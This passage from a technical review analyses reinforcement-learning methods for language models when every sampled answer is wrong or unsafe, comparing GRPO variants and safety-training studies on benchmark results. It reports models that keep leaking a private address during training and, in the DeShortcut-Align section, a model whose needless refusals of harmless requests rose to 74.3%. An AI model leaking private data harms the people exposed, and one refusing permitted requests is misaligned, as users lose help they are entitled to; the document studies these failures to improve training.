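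These advantages are small, and LENS also multiplies them by 0.25 because they come from confidence rather than from checking the answer. On the MATH test set, LENS improved single-attempt accuracy from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen-2.5-3B, averaged over two runs. Pass@16 rose by 2.6 and 1.8 points, respectively. Part of the improvement may come from mixed groups, where LENS also adjusts the penalties, although Feng and colleagues report strong gains when they adjust only the all-wrong groups.

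### Weighting penalties by uncertainty

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-ZVP, which works like GRPO on mixed groups. It penalizes the answers in all-wrong groups and rewards those in all-right groups, without comparing them with one another. The size of each token's advantage depends on its entropy, a measure of how undecided the model was when it chose that token. High-entropy tokens get higher advantages, so their penalties in all-wrong groups are milder, presumably to protect the points where the model was considering alternatives.

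Le and colleagues report that RL-ZVP beat GRPO by up to 8.61 points in accuracy and 7.77 points in pass rate on six mathematics benchmarks, and that it consistently beat methods that filter out groups whose samples all received the same reward. This conflicts with the results for Reinforce-Rej, but Reinforce applied the same full-strength penalty to every token.

The gains were much smaller in a later test by another team. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP and LENS to a shared GRPO set-up with Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Both scored close to GRPO on text, image and video tasks, with RL-ZVP gaining only 0.1 to 0.3 points. This wasn't an exact replication, because the shared set-up also reused stored prompts and the models were small, but it still gives developers reason not to count on the original gains.

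*Beyond Entropy* (2026) questions whether entropy is a good guide to which tokens were wrong, because a model can be uncertain at a correct step and confident at a mistaken one. Its method, CPO, instead estimates how likely each token is to be correct. In a test that trained only on groups whose samples were all right or all wrong, CPO beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. This test removes any help from mixed groups, but it doesn't isolate the all-wrong groups.

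### Adding virtual rewards

He and colleagues create contrast artificially. Their method, AVSPO, adds made-up rewards to a group before computing its mean and standard deviation. No answer goes with these virtual rewards, so they affect the update only through the advantages of the real answers. AVSPO uses more of them when more groups in the batch lack contrast:

K = k · √(share of groups without contrast), rounded up

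In the example batch, three of the four groups each have identical rewards, so K is 4. If violations score 0 and compliant answers score 1, AVSPO adds virtual rewards of 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025 to prompt A's group. The eight rewards then have a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.037, so each violation gets an advantage of −0.85. The same procedure gives every compliant answer to prompts C and D an advantage of +0.85.

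AVSPO therefore gives prompt A an absolute signal. The size of the virtual rewards hardly matters because dividing by the standard deviation removes it, so using 0.01 instead of 0.1 would still give −0.85. In groups of four, the advantage lies between −0.50 and −0.85, depending on K. In effect, AVSPO gives a fixed-reference advantage only to groups whose rewards are all equal, and that advantage grows somewhat in magnitude when such groups are common.

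Averaged over seven benchmarks, AVSPO beat GRPO by 3.7 to 6.1 points on six Qwen2.5 models. He and colleagues also tested its two halves separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with five seeds:

| Groups with virtual rewards | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 58.6% |
| All-right groups only | 60.8% |
| All-wrong groups only | 63.2% |
| Both | 67.2% |

Penalizing only the all-wrong groups improved accuracy by 4.6 points, which is the most direct evidence here that an absolute signal on all-failure groups can help. These runs also used small batches of only eight groups per step, because the software drew one problem per GPU on eight GPUs.

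However, GRPO training lowered all six models' accuracy on GSM8K, and AVSPO training lowered it for five of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 86.3% to 65.3% with GRPO and to 69.7% with AVSPO. Part of AVSPO's lead may therefore come from limiting the damage done by a poor training recipe.

He and colleagues also report that AVSPO cut the share of groups without contrast from 28–45% to 11–18%. Adding virtual rewards automatically creates contrast, so if they counted the groups after adding these rewards, the drop doesn't show whether the model had learned.

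### Why can many negative advantages make training unstable?

In the softmax example, a penalty lowers a sampled completion's logit by a step proportional to 1 − π, where π is the completion's probability. This factor rises from 0.40 to 0.99 as the probability falls from 60% to 1%, so the steps get larger as the completion becomes rarer. Positive updates instead get smaller as the completion's probability approaches 100%.

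This does limited harm with fresh samples, because the model seldom produces a rare completion again. But when samples are stale (from an older version of the model), training may keep penalizing an answer that the current model has almost stopped giving. Each of these updates moves probability to other answers, which may be no better.

PPO's clipping prevents only part of this. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the software sampled it. PPO and GRPO maximize

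min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. Differentiating this gives the weight on the token's score. With ε = 0.2, the weights are:

| Ratio ρ | Weight when A = +1 | Weight when A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 |

Once a penalized token's probability has fallen by 20%, the clip stops the update from lowering it further. But if the probability has risen, neither the loss nor the gradient has an upper limit. A token that has become ten times as likely (a ratio of 10) counts ten times as much as it would in a fresh sample. The gradient correctly lowers that token's probability, but a few such tokens can dominate the update.

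An all-violation group can cause this by itself. In the earlier softmax example, penalizing the second leak raised the first leak's probability from 60% to 62.6%. If the same batch also penalizes the first leak, its ratio is now above 1. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, only tokens that started out unlikely can reach large ratios. A token that started at 1% can reach a ratio of 100. Stale samples worsen the problem because the model has had longer to change. A developer can add a separate upper limit for negative advantages, but training then ignores some failures that have become more common.

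Xiong and colleagues found that clipping mattered even without negative advantages. When they removed clipping from RAFT++ but kept its correction for stale samples, it did worse than plain RAFT. The Cohere team had found clipping unnecessary, but they took only two gradient steps per batch.

GRPO and RLOO are also protected because each group's advantages sum to zero. *ASymPO* (2026) argues that this stabilizes training because the positive and negative parts of the loss roughly cancel. The two parts can become unbalanced if the software doesn't compare the current model with the one that produced the samples. With an absolute signal, an all-violation group has no positive part. Sign's advantages on prompt A sum to −4, and only prompts with compliant answers can offset them.

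None of these studies shows a model collapsing purely because of penalties on all-wrong groups. Training with Reinforce produced large gains in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, though smaller ones than GRPO. But Sign's results varied widely, which is a reason for caution, and Hu and colleagues advised developers to filter out void samples for the sake of stability.

### Lowering the baseline when samples are stale

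Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommend giving failures less weight when the samples come from another model or an older version of the model being trained. Their method, AsymRE, does this by lowering the baseline V in the advantage r − V. They prove that training improves the model if V is no higher than the expected reward. They also find that a model can safely learn from both successes and failures when the samples are fresh.

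This guarantee allows only a very small absolute signal. With V as high as the guarantee allows, a violation's advantage is −c · p, the same as with a perfectly accurate critic. At p = 1% and c = 10, that is only −0.1. Sign's baseline of 0.5 breaks the condition on every problem that the model solves less than half the time. The theorem therefore can't show that Sign is safe on stale samples, though this doesn't prove that Sign will fail on them.

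AsymRE can reinforce failures. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a version whose baseline is the group's mean minus a constant β. On prompt A with β = 1, the baseline is −11, so all four leaks get an advantage of +1. The paper shows that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a term that makes the model imitate its older version. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it the same way and explains that this keeps the model close to the answers in its data. This helps when the older model is mostly right, but on prompt A the older model had learned to leak the address.

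*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO on stale samples from an older model. AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE did better on MATH-500 (79.2% against 70.2%) and GSM8K (85.8% against 80.4%), where successes are common. GRPO did better on AMC 2023 and both AIME sets, including AIME 2025 (18.5% against 14.2%). Imitating the older model may have lowered AsymRE's accuracy on the problems that model usually got wrong.

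## What has been found when the failures are safety violations?

Studies of safety training confirm that all-violation groups can be common. The clearest improvement came from showing the model a safe answer it hadn't produced itself. There is much less evidence on whether a different baseline would help, because the two studies that examined GRPO's missing signal didn't test RLOO, plain REINFORCE++ or PPO.

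### Half of the groups were entirely unsafe

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, used plain GRPO to train Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models on harmful requests, with a reward that depended only on whether the response was safe. In half of the groups of eight, every response was unsafe, so every advantage was zero. That is about twice the share of all-wrong groups that He and colleagues counted for one model in mathematics.

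If all prompts were equally difficult, a safe-response rate of 8.3% would leave half of the groups entirely unsafe. But Qwen3-8B trained with a variant of GRPO responded safely to harmful prompts 24% of the time, and at that rate only 11% of groups would be entirely unsafe. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different runs, but it suggests that the failures cluster on particular prompts, as they do on prompt A in the example batch.

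On the hardest prompts, the share of unsafe responses stayed high throughout training while the responses became more varied. Chen and colleagues measured the variety with semantic entropy, which is high when sampled answers differ in meaning and not just in wording. They call the pattern unsafe diversification.

### The entropy argument

Their explanation starts from what is left of the training objective when every advantage is zero. In their set-up, that is a KL penalty with weight λ_KL and an entropy bonus with weight λ_H. Suppose that the model can only reach unsafe answers on this prompt. The distribution that maximizes the two remaining terms is then

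π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^α, where α = λ_KL/(λ_KL + λ_H)

If both weights are positive, α is below 1, which shifts probability from likely answers to unlikely ones. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so α is ½ and each new probability is proportional to the square root of the old one. If the reference model gives three leaks in the proportions 60 : 30 : 9, their shares become 48%, 34% and 18%, but all three still reveal the address.

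The argument assumes that the model has no realistic chance of sampling a safe answer. If the same prompt also had a safe answer with a probability of 1%, the square-root rule would raise that probability to 5.8%, making groups with both safe and unsafe answers more common. A real model can give a huge number of answers, so the outcome depends on how many of the rare ones are safe.

It also depends on using an entropy bonus. With λ_H = 0, α is 1 and the formula returns the reference model, so any diversification would need another cause, such as penalties that move probability from one leak to another. The KL penalty's weight of 1 is also 25 times the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. If the plain GRPO runs used the same weights, the entropy bonus and KL penalty may have affected the results on all-unsafe groups more than they would in an ordinary run.

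### Training on a safe reference answer

Beacon, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, adds a written safe answer for every harmful prompt. The software increases the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, including its reasoning:

J_SRS = (1/T) · Σ log π(y*_t | x, y*_1 … y*_{t−1})

Here y* is the reference answer and T is its length in tokens. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning alongside GRPO. For prompt A, the reference might be a polite refusal to give out the address.

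Apart from the division by length, the gradient is the same as if the model had sampled the refusal and received an advantage of +1. The model doesn't have to sample the refusal, so this gradient applies every time the prompt is used in training. It is also fairly strong, because the reference answer has a weight of 1. In a group of eight with one compliant response, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65, but averaging over the group reduces its weight to 0.33. The reference answer can help even when every sample is a violation, where changing the baseline only changes the noise.

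Beacon also pairs the best response in each group with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, then drops the quarter of the pairs with the smallest gap in advantage. For harmless prompts, it uses a reward that also counts usefulness and honesty, and it adds an extra KL penalty to keep the model from starting to refuse ordinary requests.

The table shows the average safety error, the mean of the harmful response rates on three benchmarks and the needless refusal rate on a fourth, XSTest. ThinkSafe is a supervised method, and Beacon takes its reference answers from ThinkSafe's training data.

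| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% | 24.94% | 5.05% | 1.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% | 15.52% | 4.50% | 1.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% | 24.69% | 29.46% | 16.26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% | 16.12% | 19.09% | 6.27% |

Beacon had the lowest error on every model and the highest average accuracy on mathematics and science questions. When Chen and colleagues had human annotators rate the Qwen3-8B results, the error was 1.94% for Beacon and 16.78% for GRPO, close to the automated figures.

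GRPO's results vary too much between models to call it ineffective for safety. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, it cut the average harmful response rate on the three benchmarks from 52% to 13%, and it did slightly better than Beacon on one of them, HarmBench (18.77% against 20.93%), but needless refusals rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. On Qwen3-4B, the increase in average error comes entirely from StrongREJECT, where harmful responses rose from 8.31% to 31.95%, while they fell on the other two harmful benchmarks. The paper doesn't explain the StrongREJECT increase, which may not be typical because each safety benchmark used only one response per prompt.

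On the two Qwen3 models, supervised training alone gave most of Beacon's improvement. For Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe accounts for about 15 of the 18 points. On the two DeepSeek models, plain GRPO did better than ThinkSafe, so reinforcement learning probably contributed more there.

### How much of the gain came from the reference answers?

Chen and colleagues removed parts of Beacon on Qwen3-8B. "Safe training responses" is the share of responses to harmful prompts that were safe.

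| Version | Safety error | Needless refusals | Safe training responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with pair filtering only | 5.16% | 10.20% | 24.34% |
| Pair filtering and reference answers | 2.36% | 14.40% | 49.74% |
| Beacon without reference answers | 4.68% | 1.60% | 50.38% |
| Beacon without pair filtering | 5.42% | 1.40% | 50.46% |
| Full Beacon | 1.88% | 1.20% | 50.64% |

The Beacon paper credits the reference answers with doubling the share of safe training responses. But Beacon without reference answers also reached 50%, so the other components can evidently produce the same rise. The reference answers seem to lower the error, which was 4.68% without them and 1.88% with the full method. Removing the pair filter raised the error even more, to 5.42%, although that filter does nothing when all the advantages in a group are equal.

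The safety column is hard to interpret because at least the second row must use a different measure from the main results. Needless refusals alone would add 3.6 points to that row's average over four benchmarks, yet its reported error is only 2.36%. Comparing the first row's 5.16% with plain GRPO's 15.52% is therefore unreliable, and the figures don't establish that dropping two middling responses from each group cut the error by two thirds.

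The team also reported that Beacon reduced the share of collapsed groups, which it defined as all-unsafe groups whose largest advantage was below 0.05 in magnitude. Standardized advantages have an average square of 1 unless the rewards are tied or almost tied, so this count includes only groups with practically identical rewards. Beacon uses graded rewards, which seldom tie, so the reduction could mean only that GRPO is ranking one unsafe answer above another. Beacon also lowered the share of all-unsafe groups, which is a better measure.

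### Did restoring the advantages help?

The main results don't include RLOO, REINFORCE++ or PPO, so they can't show whether a different baseline would have been enough. A further comparison on Qwen3-8B comes closer to the question, because it includes three methods intended to repair GRPO's advantages:

| Method | Average safety error |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.52% |
| NGRPO | 16.09% |
| GDPO | 16.10% |
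| MDP-GRPO | 16.54% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | 12.49% |
| Beacon | 1.88% |

NGRPO (Negative-enhanced GRPO) is the most relevant of these. Chen and colleagues group it with AVSPO and RL-ZVP as a method that rebuilds missing advantages or adds virtual samples. AVSPO and RL-ZVP, which penalize all-wrong groups, had both beaten GRPO in mathematics, but NGRPO did no better than GRPO here. This is evidence that restoring the negative signal helps little, but it comes from only one model, and the heavy KL penalty may have limited all the variants.

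Beacon may have done so much better because a reference answer shows the model what to do, not only what to avoid, but the comparison changes too many things at once to establish this.

### A learned multiplier still multiplies zero

Developers sometimes set a limit on safety violations and adjust the penalty for them during training, instead of choosing a fixed penalty. Safe RLHF does this with a Lagrange multiplier that balances helpfulness against harm. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) cites it among earlier work. Constrained GRPO, from February 2026, brings learned multipliers to GRPO.

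Let h be a completion's helpfulness, let v be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and let d be the violation rate that the developer permits. The combined reward is h − λ · v, and a standard rule for the multiplier λ is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured violation rate − d))

where η is a step size. The multiplier grows for as long as the model violates the rule too often.

GRPO's usual standardization interferes with this. Suppose a group of four contains a helpful leak, a helpful compliant answer and two unhelpful compliant answers. The software can combine the two rewards and then standardize the total, or it can standardize h and v separately and then apply the multiplier, as Constrained GRPO does. The results for the leak, and for the lead of the helpful compliant answer over the unhelpful ones, are:

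| λ | Leak's advantage, combined first | Leak's advantage, standardized first | Helpful answer's lead, combined first | Helpful answer's lead, standardized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −1.72 | −16.3 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 100 | −1.73 | −172 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

If the software combines the rewards before standardizing them, the penalty on the leak soon reaches GRPO's ceiling of 1.73, and a larger multiplier mainly removes the training signal for helpfulness. Standardizing each reward before combining them lets a larger multiplier strengthen the penalty while preserving that signal.

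Neither order helps on prompt A. Every completion has v = 1, so subtracting the group's mean leaves 0, and multiplying by λ still gives 0. If one of the four leaks is helpful, training still reinforces it, as under plain GRPO.

Meanwhile, the multiplier λ keeps rising, because its update uses the raw violation rate. Suppose training fixes prompt B but not prompt A. A quarter of the samples in the batch are still violations, so with a limit of 5% and η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.02 per step, or 20 over 1,000 steps. The growing penalty acts only on mixed groups, where it may make the model overcautious. To push against prompt A's leaks, the software would have to use a baseline from outside the group. If it subtracted the permitted rate of 5% instead of the group's mean, each leak would get −0.95 · λ.

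### An alternative that doesn't compare answers within a group

Latif and colleagues tried to restore the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small open model that its developers had trained heavily for reasoning. They used evolution strategies, which don't calculate a gradient from sampled answers. At each step, the software makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to each copy's parameters. Every copy answers ten prompts once, and its fitness f_i is its average reward. The software standardizes the 30 fitness values and uses them to weight the noise:

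update direction = (1/30) · Σ z_i · ε_i

Here ε_i is the noise added to copy i and z_i is that copy's standardized fitness. The model therefore moves towards the noise that raised the reward. The full method, ESPG, also pulls the parameters back towards their starting values and adds a safety instruction to every prompt during training. A model that always answers unsafely gives no contrast to learn from, so Latif and colleagues use the instruction to make some safe answers more likely. They remove it for the test.

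ESPG trained on only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. GRPO showed no learning on the same set, so the team gave it 1,000 prompts. The test used 200 other harmful requests, with eight responses to each:

| Method | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO, 1,000 prompts | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies without the pull towards the start | 13.8% | 91.5% |
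| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |

GRPO may have stalled because all the responses in a group earned the same reward, but Latif and colleagues mainly mean groups in which every response was safe. With the safety instruction in place, the model may refuse a harmful request eight times out of eight. Training used each of the 30 prompts about 80 times in 300 steps, so prompts the model had already learned would have supplied little further signal. The team didn't report how many groups had equal rewards.

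Their exploratory GRPO runs don't fit this explanation very well:

| Prompts used for GRPO | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| 30 | 21.3% |
| 50 | 23.7% |
| 100 | 19.5% |
| 500 | 17.4% |
| 800 | 16.6% |
| 1,000 | 15.2% |

A model that receives no signal should have an unsafe rate near its starting rate of 15.4%. With 30 prompts, the rate was about six points higher. Something may have made the model less safe, or the runs may have differed in other ways. Their settings aren't documented fully enough to tell.

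In the main run, GRPO also earned a higher average training reward than ESPG, so its weak test result can't be due just to a lack of reward. It did well with the safety instruction present but lost the benefit without it, which looks more like a failure to carry safe behaviour over to ordinary prompts than a failure of the baseline. The comparison is also limited because each method had one training seed, ESPG used 90,000 completions to GRPO's 19,200, and the same Claude model judged both the training and the test. Latif and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer.

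Evolution strategies still need some contrast between rewards. If every copy answered only prompt A and every answer was a full leak, all 30 fitness values would be equal and the reward would provide no update. With a mixed set of prompts, fitness varies, but partly because some copies happen to draw harder prompts than others. A copy that draws prompt A gets a lower fitness even if its noise made no difference to the answer. Plain REINFORCE++ gets the same kind of variance from comparing rewards across prompts.

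ESPG reduces the problem with graded rewards. Its judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 by how fully it carries out a harmful request, so an answer that leaks only part of the address can get a higher reward than one that leaks all of it. GRPO used the same graded rewards, so it could also have learned from such differences.

### Leaving out the hardest prompts

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) filter the harmful requests used for reinforcement learning, keeping those of moderate difficulty. This filter would probably remove prompt A before training, so all-violation groups would be rare during GRPO training. The model could still become safer on the removed prompts if what it learned from the others carried over.

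In Liu and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO raised the average rate at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B resisted harmful requests on ordinary safety benchmarks from 46% to 99.9%. The model also resisted every request in a sample of 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. In Beacon's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation trained with plain GRPO still gave harmful responses to 36.5% of WildJailbreak prompts. The two teams used different training prompts, rewards and settings, but both used the same kind of baseline, so GRPO's standardization alone can't explain Beacon's poor GRPO results.

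The high resistance came with severe overcaution, as the model's average rate of needless refusals rose from 1.7% to 74.3%. Much of what it learned seems to have been superficial. It first tied refusal to the formatting that surrounds a chat prompt, then increasingly to sensitive words. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal became very weak. The model's answers were succeeding in training, so GRPO had few differences in reward left to learn from, even though the model was still refusing many harmless requests on the separate tests.

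*DeShortcut-Align* adds harmless prompts that contain the same sensitive words as the harmful ones, and penalizes the model for refusing them. It also trains the model to give the same safe answer when the chat formatting is hidden. With both changes, needless refusals fell to 31% while average resistance stayed at 97%. The harmless prompts add a new distinction to the reward, but they don't help with a harmful prompt on which every sample is a violation. The reported averages also don't show how the model behaves on the prompts that the difficulty filter removed.

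Liu and colleagues also applied PPO with the same reward as GRPO, which is the right starting point for comparing a critic with group averages, but their main results cover only GRPO. A fuller test would train copies of one model on the same harmful prompts, using GRPO, RLOO, plain REINFORCE++ and PPO, and keep the prompts for which every sample is a violation. It would also report separately how often each trained model still violates the rule on those prompts.
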